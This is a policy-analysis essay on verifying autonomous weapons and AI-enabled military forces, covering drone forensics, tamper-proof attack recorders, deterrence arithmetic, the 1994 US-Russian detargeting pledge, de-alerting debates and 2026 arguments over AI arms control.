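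A recovered drone may contain flight logs, pictures and video, and its parts can help show whether it was autonomous. Kallenborn considers the lack of any means of receiving commands strong evidence of autonomy, and the lack of a specialised AI chip strong evidence against it. Finding such a chip proves little, because it may only assist a drone whose operator still picks the targets. A missing chip is probably weaker evidence than he suggests, since Mittelsteadt noted that small drones may manage with ordinary processors.

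A drone's parts can leave it unclear whether software or a pilot chose its targets, as with the Russian V2U attack drone. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence examined captured V2Us and said they can search for and select targets by themselves. They carry a small Nvidia computer suited to running AI models. They also have a mobile network modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian operator, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025), and a pilot can fly them over that connection.

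In May 2025 the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii "Flash" Beskrestnov reported that seven V2U drones had circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived at cars and people in the market. Inspecting the drones' parts can't establish whether a pilot or a program chose those targets. The phone company's records might show whether the drones were connected to its network at the time. If a drone was offline, no pilot was controlling it over that network.

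TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports that a Molniya, another Russian drone, hit a Ukrainian facility with only a camera and a computer on board and no visible control antenna. Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defence minister, took this as a sign that navigation, targeting and attack are all becoming autonomous.

This is strong evidence by Kallenborn's test, but it mainly suggests that nobody steered the drone during the attack. Someone could have chosen the building before launch and loaded pictures of the route. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the expert group that negotiates on autonomous weapons, counts a weapon as autonomous only if it can select its target without an operator's intervention. A drone sent to one particular building arguably doesn't select its target.

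To settle the question, investigators would need the drone's software or its target file, but encryption or a self-destruct charge could make both unavailable. JAPCC's *Drone Forensics* advises analysts to examine the whole system, including the remote controller, but the attacker normally keeps the controller. The country under attack usually holds the wreck and has its own interest in the answer. No independent laboratory has publicly confirmed even which chip the Molniya carried.

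Wrecks would be more useful as evidence under the Gubrud and Altmann scheme. If every armed drone had to be registered and carry a glass box, investigators who found a wreck without a box could report a violation without knowing what the drone's software did.

### Why the next update doesn't spoil the evidence

If the owner installs a new model on the evening after the attack on the truck, the recordings, hashes and launch time stay the same, and inspectors can still examine them a year and 61 updates later. A finding about a past attack therefore stays valid through updates that make a finding about the fleet's configuration less and less reliable.

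Random checks therefore work much better here than at the bases, where the evidence could disappear within days. Suppose the owner carried out 5,000 attacks in a year and 50 lacked proper human control. If the recordings reveal the fault, the treaty body has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 50 by checking a random sample of 300, even if it draws the sample long afterwards.

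An update could still leave gaps in future records. Gubrud and Altmann would let the drone's glass box detect a launch itself, rely on a signal from the weapon, or do both. If the box relied only on the signal, new software could stop sending it, so the box should have its own launch sensor.

### Attacks missing from the record

The random sample is useful only if all 50 attacks are in the records. A state could fire from an unregistered drone or disconnect the glass box, and the treaty body would then have to learn of the attack another way. Anews notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

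Altmann suggests looking for swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control, or for reactions too fast for a human. He would also collect witness reports and search the internet. Kallenborn proposes similar signs of autonomy but warns that drones flying pre-programmed routes can look like an autonomous swarm. He thinks drones that adapt to events along the way are stronger evidence. Inspectors could also compare the number of missiles used with the number of recorded launches.

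A state might also refuse to hand over recordings it has. Altmann says it is unknown whether states will release them, and even a state that did not use an autonomous weapon could have a strong reason not to. Footage that proves a human chose the target may also prove that the human killed civilians unlawfully. A government might rather be suspected of using an autonomous weapon than give investigators that video.

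Gubrud and Altmann would let states reveal only selected details of a recording. But inspectors can check a single hash only against the complete recording, so the glass box would have to hash the video, commands and identities separately.

### What still has to be built

Altmann wants engineers to use simulations to test the glass boxes, their algorithms and the link to the treaty body. The scheme still needs rules for weapons destroyed in the attack and a way to include automatic close-in defences, such as the guns that protect ships from missiles. He also asks for a systematic study of cheating and ways to prevent it.

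Hardware trials would then need governments to cooperate. Altmann cites as one model the United Kingdom–Norway Initiative, in which the two countries worked together on methods for verifying nuclear disarmament. Nobody appears to have published a trial or detailed critique of his scheme since April 2024. Its error rate in the field is unknown, including how often attacks that followed the rules would fail the checks.

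Diplomats have moved towards having states investigate incidents themselves. The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems would rely on states' own "internal mechanisms" and contains no role for an outside body. It would allow some autonomous weapons, provided that people limit the types of target and the area, duration and number of attacks.

The Gubrud and Altmann scheme would need changes to fit such a rule, because a lawful attack might not involve a fire command from an operator. The console would have to record the limits someone set before the mission, and the weapon would have to record whether it stayed within them. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a provision that only a human may change a weapon's target and mission parameters, and the same recorders could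 log those changes.

States could begin keeping secure records without waiting for a treaty. Altmann suggests doing so as a confidence-building measure, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes and confirming on request that a recording is genuine.

### Before the first attack

The scheme produces no evidence about combat until combat begins. If the drones' owner has been at peace for ten years, the treaty body has no attacks to examine. If the owner has fought a small war with an operator approving every strike, the records show that it kept the rule in that war, but not whether an autonomous mode is ready for the next one or whether a model has become better at finding a rival's missile launchers.

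Gubrud and Altmann recognise part of this limit. They consider their full package of inspections, records and investigations sufficient for a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people and "nonstrategic military targets", but say states may need stronger measures for threats of strategic importance. They also expect a powerful autonomous weapon to need extensive development and testing under fully autonomous control, which would be hard to hide.

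That was a reasonable expectation in 2013, but an owner can now do much of the testing during ordinary missions. The software could choose targets in the background without firing, and engineers could later compare its choices with the operators'. The glass boxes would correctly record that a human controlled every attack.

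## Judging whether a verified state lasts long enough to steady deterrence

A government that wants to know now whether its missiles would survive a surprise attack has only its inspectors' findings, some of them weeks old, because it can't wait for combat records. It has to decide how far to rely on those findings.

To deter a rival, a country may not need up-to-date knowledge of every model the rival runs. Deterrence works if a potential attacker believes that enough of its target's weapons would survive to do the attacker more harm than it could hope to gain. A change in the attacker's software matters only as far as it reduces the number of weapons that would survive.

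Suppose the owner of the 1,000 drones faces a rival with N mobile missile launchers. In a surprise attack, the drones find a share f of the launchers and destroy a share k of those they find. On average, the number that survive is:

S = N × (1 − f × k)

The table assumes that the drones destroy 80 percent of the launchers they find.

| Share of launchers found | Survivors out of 100 | Survivors out of 40 |
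|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76 | 30 |
| 60% | 52 | 21 |
| 90% | 28 | 11 |

Suppose 20 surviving launchers are enough to deter the attack, and the attacker destroys 80 percent of the launchers its drones find. If retraining raises the share the drones can find from 30 to 90 percent, a rival that starts with 100 launchers still has 28 left. It would want to know about the new model but could safely find out months late. A rival that starts with 40 drops from about 30 survivors to 11, so a baseline from before the retraining is dangerously out of date.

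These averages do not show a serious risk. If all 100 launchers sit under the same kind of camouflage net, a model that learns to recognise the net might find nearly all of them at once. A government can reduce this risk without inspections by varying its camouflage and putting some of its missiles on submarines.

### A crisis tonight and an arms race over ten years

Strategists distinguish two kinds of stability. *Crisis stability* exists when neither side would gain by striking first, even if both expect a war. *Arms race stability* exists when neither side feels it has to build weapons against the worst case.

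In a crisis, a government may have a few hours to decide whether to scatter its launchers. The drones' owner could install a reserve model by radio in minutes, so the government should give almost no weight to a days-old software hash. The half-lives calculated earlier don't help either, because they assume the owner has no plan to deceive. A month-old count of the drones and their munitions would still be useful if the owner can't build many more in a month.

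Decisions about an arms race take much longer. If a new launcher takes five years to order and build, the rival's planners can work with inspection results that are several months old. But they have to guess how good the drones will be in five years, after about 300 more software versions. For an average of 20 launchers to survive, the rival needs 27 if the drones will find 30 percent of them, and 72 if the drones will find 90 percent. Planners who don't know which to expect could therefore build 45 more launchers than they need, and the drones' owner might respond by building more drones. A record of how the drones' performance had risen over several years would help these planners more than an exact test of this week's version.

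### Missiles aimed at the ocean

On 14 January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced in Moscow that by 30 May their countries' strategic missiles would no longer be aimed at any target. The promise concerned computer settings that either country could change back almost at once. The declaration, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting*, also promised that the two countries would no longer run their nuclear forces day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries".

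Neither side had to move a missile or a warhead. Three of the four American missile types would contain no targeting information, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The computers on the fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference point, so the Americans aimed those missiles at open ocean.

Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command systems at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that the Russian military had put its missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in their memory (*Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, 1997). He said that one order over a computer network called Signal-A could aim all the silo-based missiles at the United States again in ten seconds, and that the Americans could re-aim theirs just as quickly.

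Vladimir Kozin of the Russian Foreign Ministry, who defended the agreement in *Nukes Without Targets* (The Moscow Times), conceded that crews could reverse it within minutes by reloading their computers. On American submarines, the agreement may not have delayed a launch, because loading the wartime targets was already part of the launch sequence that Blair (2007) describes.

The agreement also had no provision for verification. Kozin thought that tamper-proof tags on the missiles' computers could report to a distant monitoring centre by satellite, though he admitted that this would hardly work for a submerged submarine. Even perfect tags would have been little use, because conversion took only ten seconds and the other side would have learned of the change at about the moment the missiles left their silos.

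Supporters claimed that the agreement had political value and would limit the damage from an accidental launch. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, accepted detargeting as a step with "significant political potential but no deterrent or war fighting impact", according to *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a study from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. An American missile launched by mistake would have landed in the sea, but Blair testified that a Russian one would automatically switch back to its main wartime target, which might be Chicago. If he was right, Russia got almost all of the benefit in an accident.

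The agreement did little direct harm, because both countries kept their missiles ready and neither relied on the other's promise. But Congressman Curt Weldon feared that it would reassure American voters and make them want to cut defence spending. In a debate in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), he counted 130 occasions on which Clinton had told Americans that no Russian missiles were pointed at them. Weldon said the Pentagon had already reported that it could not verify this. His concern applies to any finding about software. An out-of-date finding does the most damage when a government has reduced its own defences because of it.

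Promises without checks are common. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight at all.

### Taking weapons off alert

Blair wanted both countries to go much further and lengthen the time they would need to launch their weapons, a measure called *de-alerting*. In *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, he estimates that each side keeps about a third of its strategic arsenal ready to launch within minutes, and he examines four kinds of de-alerting steps.

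| Step | Time to reverse it | How well the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Drop plans for quick or massive launches and remove targets in earnest | Many hours to retarget, many days to restore the old procedures | Poorly |
| Turn on safety switches in missile silos and leave key launch electronics off submarines | About 24 hours for most of the force | Modestly |
| Separate warheads from missiles but keep both widely dispersed | Days to weeks | Well |
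| Move warheads to central depots | Weeks to months | Well, but it would have to account for every single warhead |

Steps that take longer to reverse are easier to check because they involve moving large objects. Bailey and Barish (1998), in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, a critique from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, are more pessimistic about the safety switches. They expect a country could undo such measures within hours and consider verification virtually impossible even with constant, highly intrusive surveillance.

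Their main objection is that weapons off alert are less likely to survive an attack, which makes a first strike more attractive to an enemy. They also fear that in a crisis, each side might suspect the other of secretly restoring its weapons and race to restore its own. The side that finished first could destroy the other's weapons before they were ready. The Obama administration rejected lower alert rates in 2010 partly for this reason. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time* describes a related worry, that leaders with de-alerted forces would have to take provocative steps earlier in a crisis than leaders whose forces were already on alert.

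Ted Warner, a Pentagon official, told Congress in 1999 that many of the proposed measures could not be verified, and that the verifiable ones, such as removing warheads, would be highly destabilising in a crisis.

Blair replies that today's forces would already race to a higher state of alert in a crisis, and that a well-designed plan could remove the advantage of winning that race. Under his dispersed option, the United States would keep 225 unarmed missiles in silos, their warheads in 225 neighbouring silos, and further weapons on submarines. An attacker who finished re-arming a day early would still face hundreds of separate targets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear De-Alerting Panel at the United Nations* reports that Valery Yarynich, a retired Russian colonel who had worked at a research centre of the General Staff, also argued that both countries could lower alert levels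 without making a crisis more dangerous. In 2015 a commission of military experts proposed starting cautiously by taking 20 percent of each side's forces off alert within a year, according to Global Zero's *Hair-Trigger Alert*.

UNIDIR calls the race a "straw man" and points to the Pentagon's own actions. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that loading nuclear weapons onto ships during a crisis could send an exaggerated signal. Two years later he ordered the whole surface fleet to unload them, so returning them to sea would mean sending that signal. The Air Force also planned to return its B-1B bombers to nuclear duty within six months if necessary, a process Russia could easily have seen.

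In these examples, the Pentagon accepted the risk for part of its arsenal while it kept other weapons on alert. No crisis has tested what would happen if both countries had taken nearly everything off alert. The objection seems strongest where a small head start would be decisive. Blair accepts this for central depots, which a few hidden warheads could destroy, and he would allow such depots only under strict conditions.

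If the owner could send a launcher-finding model to the drones by radio, a promise to keep it off the fleet would be much like the 1994 agreement. Neither side could see the other break the promise, so in a crisis each might assume the other already had. Allowing updates only at a monitored depot would be closer to removing warheads, because the owner could change just 16 drones a day, in front of foreign inspectors. But Bailey and Barish expect that in a crisis hosts would come to regard inspectors as "enemy agents" and restrict their access, which would probably make the crisis worse.

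### Promises that a stronger state need not keep

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives a more general account of why such promises fail. Fearon asked why two governments that both expect a war to be costly don't agree on its likely outcome and avoid fighting. One answer is the *commitment problem*. A state that is about to become stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but nothing will make it keep the promise later, so its rival may prefer to fight while the odds are still good.

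Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. The state that is losing ground would win a war today with a probability of 60 percent, and the war would cost it 20, so fighting is worth 60 − 20 = 40. Its opponent is about to install software that would cut that probability to 30 percent. If they later divide the territory according to their strength, the weakened state gets 30. War today is the better choice for it whenever:

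(p₁ − p₂) × V > c

Here p₁ and p₂ are its chances of winning now and later, V is the value of the territory and c is the cost of the war. In the example, 30 is greater than 20. The opponent could offer 45 after the update, which would leave both states better off than a war. But it could offer 30 instead once the software was running.

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced the commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can keep its rival content with a series of small concessions. Software could make a shift very rapid, and governments may not control the timing, since companies build many of the most capable models. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations.

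However, the theory doesn't fit a secret update perfectly. The declining state in the example sees the change coming and has time to attack. If the owner of the drones changes them overnight without notice, its rival finds out afterwards or not at all. That leaves no period in which a preventive war would make sense, though the rival would have a permanent reason to worry.

Advance notice of a software change could give a rival a reason to attack before the change takes effect. Under a 16-day waiting period, the rival would know the date from which its launchers would be easier to find. In calm times it would probably use the 16 days to move them or change their camouflage. In a crisis, some of its generals might recommend attacking before the 16 days ended. Notice is therefore safest when the government receiving it can use it to protect its forces.

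The damage a war would do matters even more. If retaliation would harm the declining state more than the territory is worth to it, no change in the odds of winning can make an attack worthwhile. Secure nuclear forces on both sides therefore remove much of the danger from ordinary software improvements, but not from an update that threatens those forces themselves.

### What inspectors take home

Inspections could solve a commitment problem if they exposed a broken promise in time to cancel the benefit of breaking it. But in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the access a state needs to judge whether its adversary is complying may also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. Daley, discussing their work, explains that this trade-off is worst where permitted and forbidden activities share a building. Agreement is possible only if some level of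 access reassures one side without endangering the other.

Fast updates make each visit less reassuring, but they might also reduce the danger that inspectors learn something a rival can exploit. Suppose inspectors discover that the drones' vision model mistakes a certain striped pattern for a road. The rival could paint its launchers with stripes. If the owner replaces the model six days later, the stripes may stop working, and the discovery would then be less useful to the rival than knowing the thickness of a tank's armour. By this argument, an owner who updates often could be more open than one whose weapons stay the same for 20 years.

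Nobody appears to have tested this idea, and it holds for only part of what inspectors learn. They would also see the drones' cameras, processors and radio links, the layout of the bases, and how long technicians take to load a file. That information would stay useful for months or years. A retrained model may also keep some of the weaknesses of the model it came from, particularly if the engineers trained it on much the same pictures. Daley adds that an inspected state has to consider what a rival might work out from stored data with future analytical tools, as well as what it can work out today.

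Timing also favours an attacker. A government can exploit a discovery that stays useful for only six days if it plans to attack within that time, but the same discovery is worthless for planning defences over the next decade.

Because its secrets go out of date quickly, the owner could more safely let inspectors test old versions of the software. Every few months, it might offer them a model it had retired at least 60 days earlier. The inspectors would learn little that helped them fight the current fleet, because ten newer versions would have replaced that model. They would still learn how quickly the drones were getting better at finding launchers, which a planner worried about an arms race needs to know. The tests would not help a government in a crisis, which would need to know what the current software can do. The owner would also have to keep the tests from revealing weaknesses that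 the current version still has.

### The argument over AI verification in 2026

Daley thinks two rivals might agree to give each other warning of AI advances even if they would refuse to limit them. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Both could keep building better models, but each would be less likely to be taken by surprise. He thinks this could appeal to governments that doubt a lead would last, but a government that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to join.

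Even willing governments could find it hard to agree on enough access. In Daley's account, fear of spying leads a state to restrict what monitors may see, which leaves doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. He wants engineers to design monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else, and he wants the inspected side to be able to check what the monitors collected. He admits that nobody has shown this can work against a determined government.

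He also writes that detecting a forbidden training run after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Most checks on fielded drones would come at that stage or later.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole enterprise. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts and officials made sure that the United States complied. In their view, Washington should deny China advanced chips and move as fast as it can. They also argue that one model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section with this passage, which they then edited.)

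The point about inventory is strong for a general-purpose model on a command network, because its owner can give it a new task without updating it. It is weaker for a drone, which has a known range, a camera and a limited load of explosives. The paper's alternative also depends on keeping track of equipment. The paper describes how restricted chips have reached China despite export controls, and if inspectors couldn't account for chips under a treaty, customs officials would struggle to do so without one. The worry about unequal compliance is harder to answer, because a state that cheats with a finished model benefits the same day, while its honest partner is still gathering evidence.

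Panda and James McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, see more value in imperfect checks. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), they argue that good verification keeps governments from planning for the worst case. By that standard, inspectors don't need to know exactly what is on the drones today if they can rule out some of the frightening possibilities. In the earlier example, the planner needed 72 launchers for fear that drones would find 90 percent of them. If inspectors could show that the drones would find less than 60 percent for five years, 39 launchers would be enough.

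Panda and McKeon also complain that people who apply nuclear lessons to AI tend to mix two kinds of verification. Nuclear safeguards cover a country's civil programme, while arms control inspectors check that armed rivals are keeping to agreed limits. The distinction affects how much delay in detecting a violation a government can accept. A missed diversion of plutonium could give a country its first bomb, but a missed software update between two well-armed rivals changes how many weapons would survive an attack, perhaps by very little. Detection times borrowed from nuclear safeguards may therefore be stricter than a government with 100 launchers needs, but not stricter than one with 40 needs.

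### Counting launchers, interceptors and chips

Inspectors could make a claim about the next five years only if they based it on things that take years to change. A treaty could limit launchers, munitions, aircraft and computing capacity instead of software, since these are among the parts of a force that change more slowly and are easier to see. Each government would then assume that its rival's software was as good as the equipment allowed.

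| What inspectors count | What the count limits | What new software could still improve |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drones and munitions | Targets the owner can hit at once | Drones needed for each target, and how many targets they find |
| Missile-defence interceptors | Warheads the defence can stop | How many interceptors it wastes on decoys |
| Long-range missiles and launchers | Size of an attack | Choice and timing of targets |
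| Chips and data centres | Large training runs | Results from small amounts of fine-tuning |

The approach works best for interceptors. Suppose a country has 44 interceptors, and decoys fool its radar so easily that it uses four for every warhead it stops. Against 60 incoming warheads, it would stop 11 and let 49 through. If new model weights, of the kind Lockheed Martin advertises for Aegis, allowed it to use one interceptor per warhead, it would stop 44 and let 16 through. A foreign inspector who counted interceptors wouldn't notice the change, but could be sure that the defence would never stop more than 44 warheads at once.

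That certainty requires a larger arsenal. If the other side needs 20 warheads to arrive, it has to be able to launch 64 against the better software but only 31 against the worse. A planner who can't verify which software is in use has to prepare for 64. The treaty has prevented an unlimited arms race, but the other side still has reason to build 33 more warheads than it would need against the worse software.

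The same approach works badly for cheap drones. At the rates Bondar reported from Ukraine, 1,000 drones without AI guidance could hit about 118 targets, because each target takes eight or nine drones. With AI guidance that needed only one drone per target, they could hit 1,000. To guarantee that 20 of a rival's 100 launchers survived whatever software the drones ran, a treaty would have to allow only 80 drones within range, and few owners would give up 92 percent of their fleet. A country that built a million drones a year could also replace all 1,000 in less than nine hours, so a verified count could become outdated about as quickly as a software hash.

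Limits on range and location might do better. If the drones can fly 200 kilometres and their bases are 500 kilometres from the nearest launcher, retraining or replacing their model can't put the launchers within reach unless someone also moves the drones. Satellites might detect a large move, but a few trucks at night could carry enough drones to threaten the launchers.

Computing capacity also changes slowly, and Daley considers it a workable warning sign for now. But engineers keep finding ways to train better models on the same chips, and a model can improve without a new training run.

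A state could therefore become much more dangerous without exceeding any of these limits. Its analysts might use a new model to combine pictures from existing satellites and drones, and find 90 percent of a rival's launchers instead of 30 percent. Or they might detect submarines in sonar recordings that nobody had been able to interpret. There seems to be no public case of a software update alone making a nuclear force vulnerable. This is only mildly reassuring, because a government that managed it would have good reason to keep it secret.

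A count of equipment covers almost none of the threat from attacks on computer networks. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, though reviewers had manually checked only about 198. Blair listed cyberattack as a growing threat to nuclear command systems, mainly because an intruder might cause an unauthorised launch. An intruder might also be able to block an authorised launch, in which case all 100 launchers could survive an attack but never receive the order to fire.
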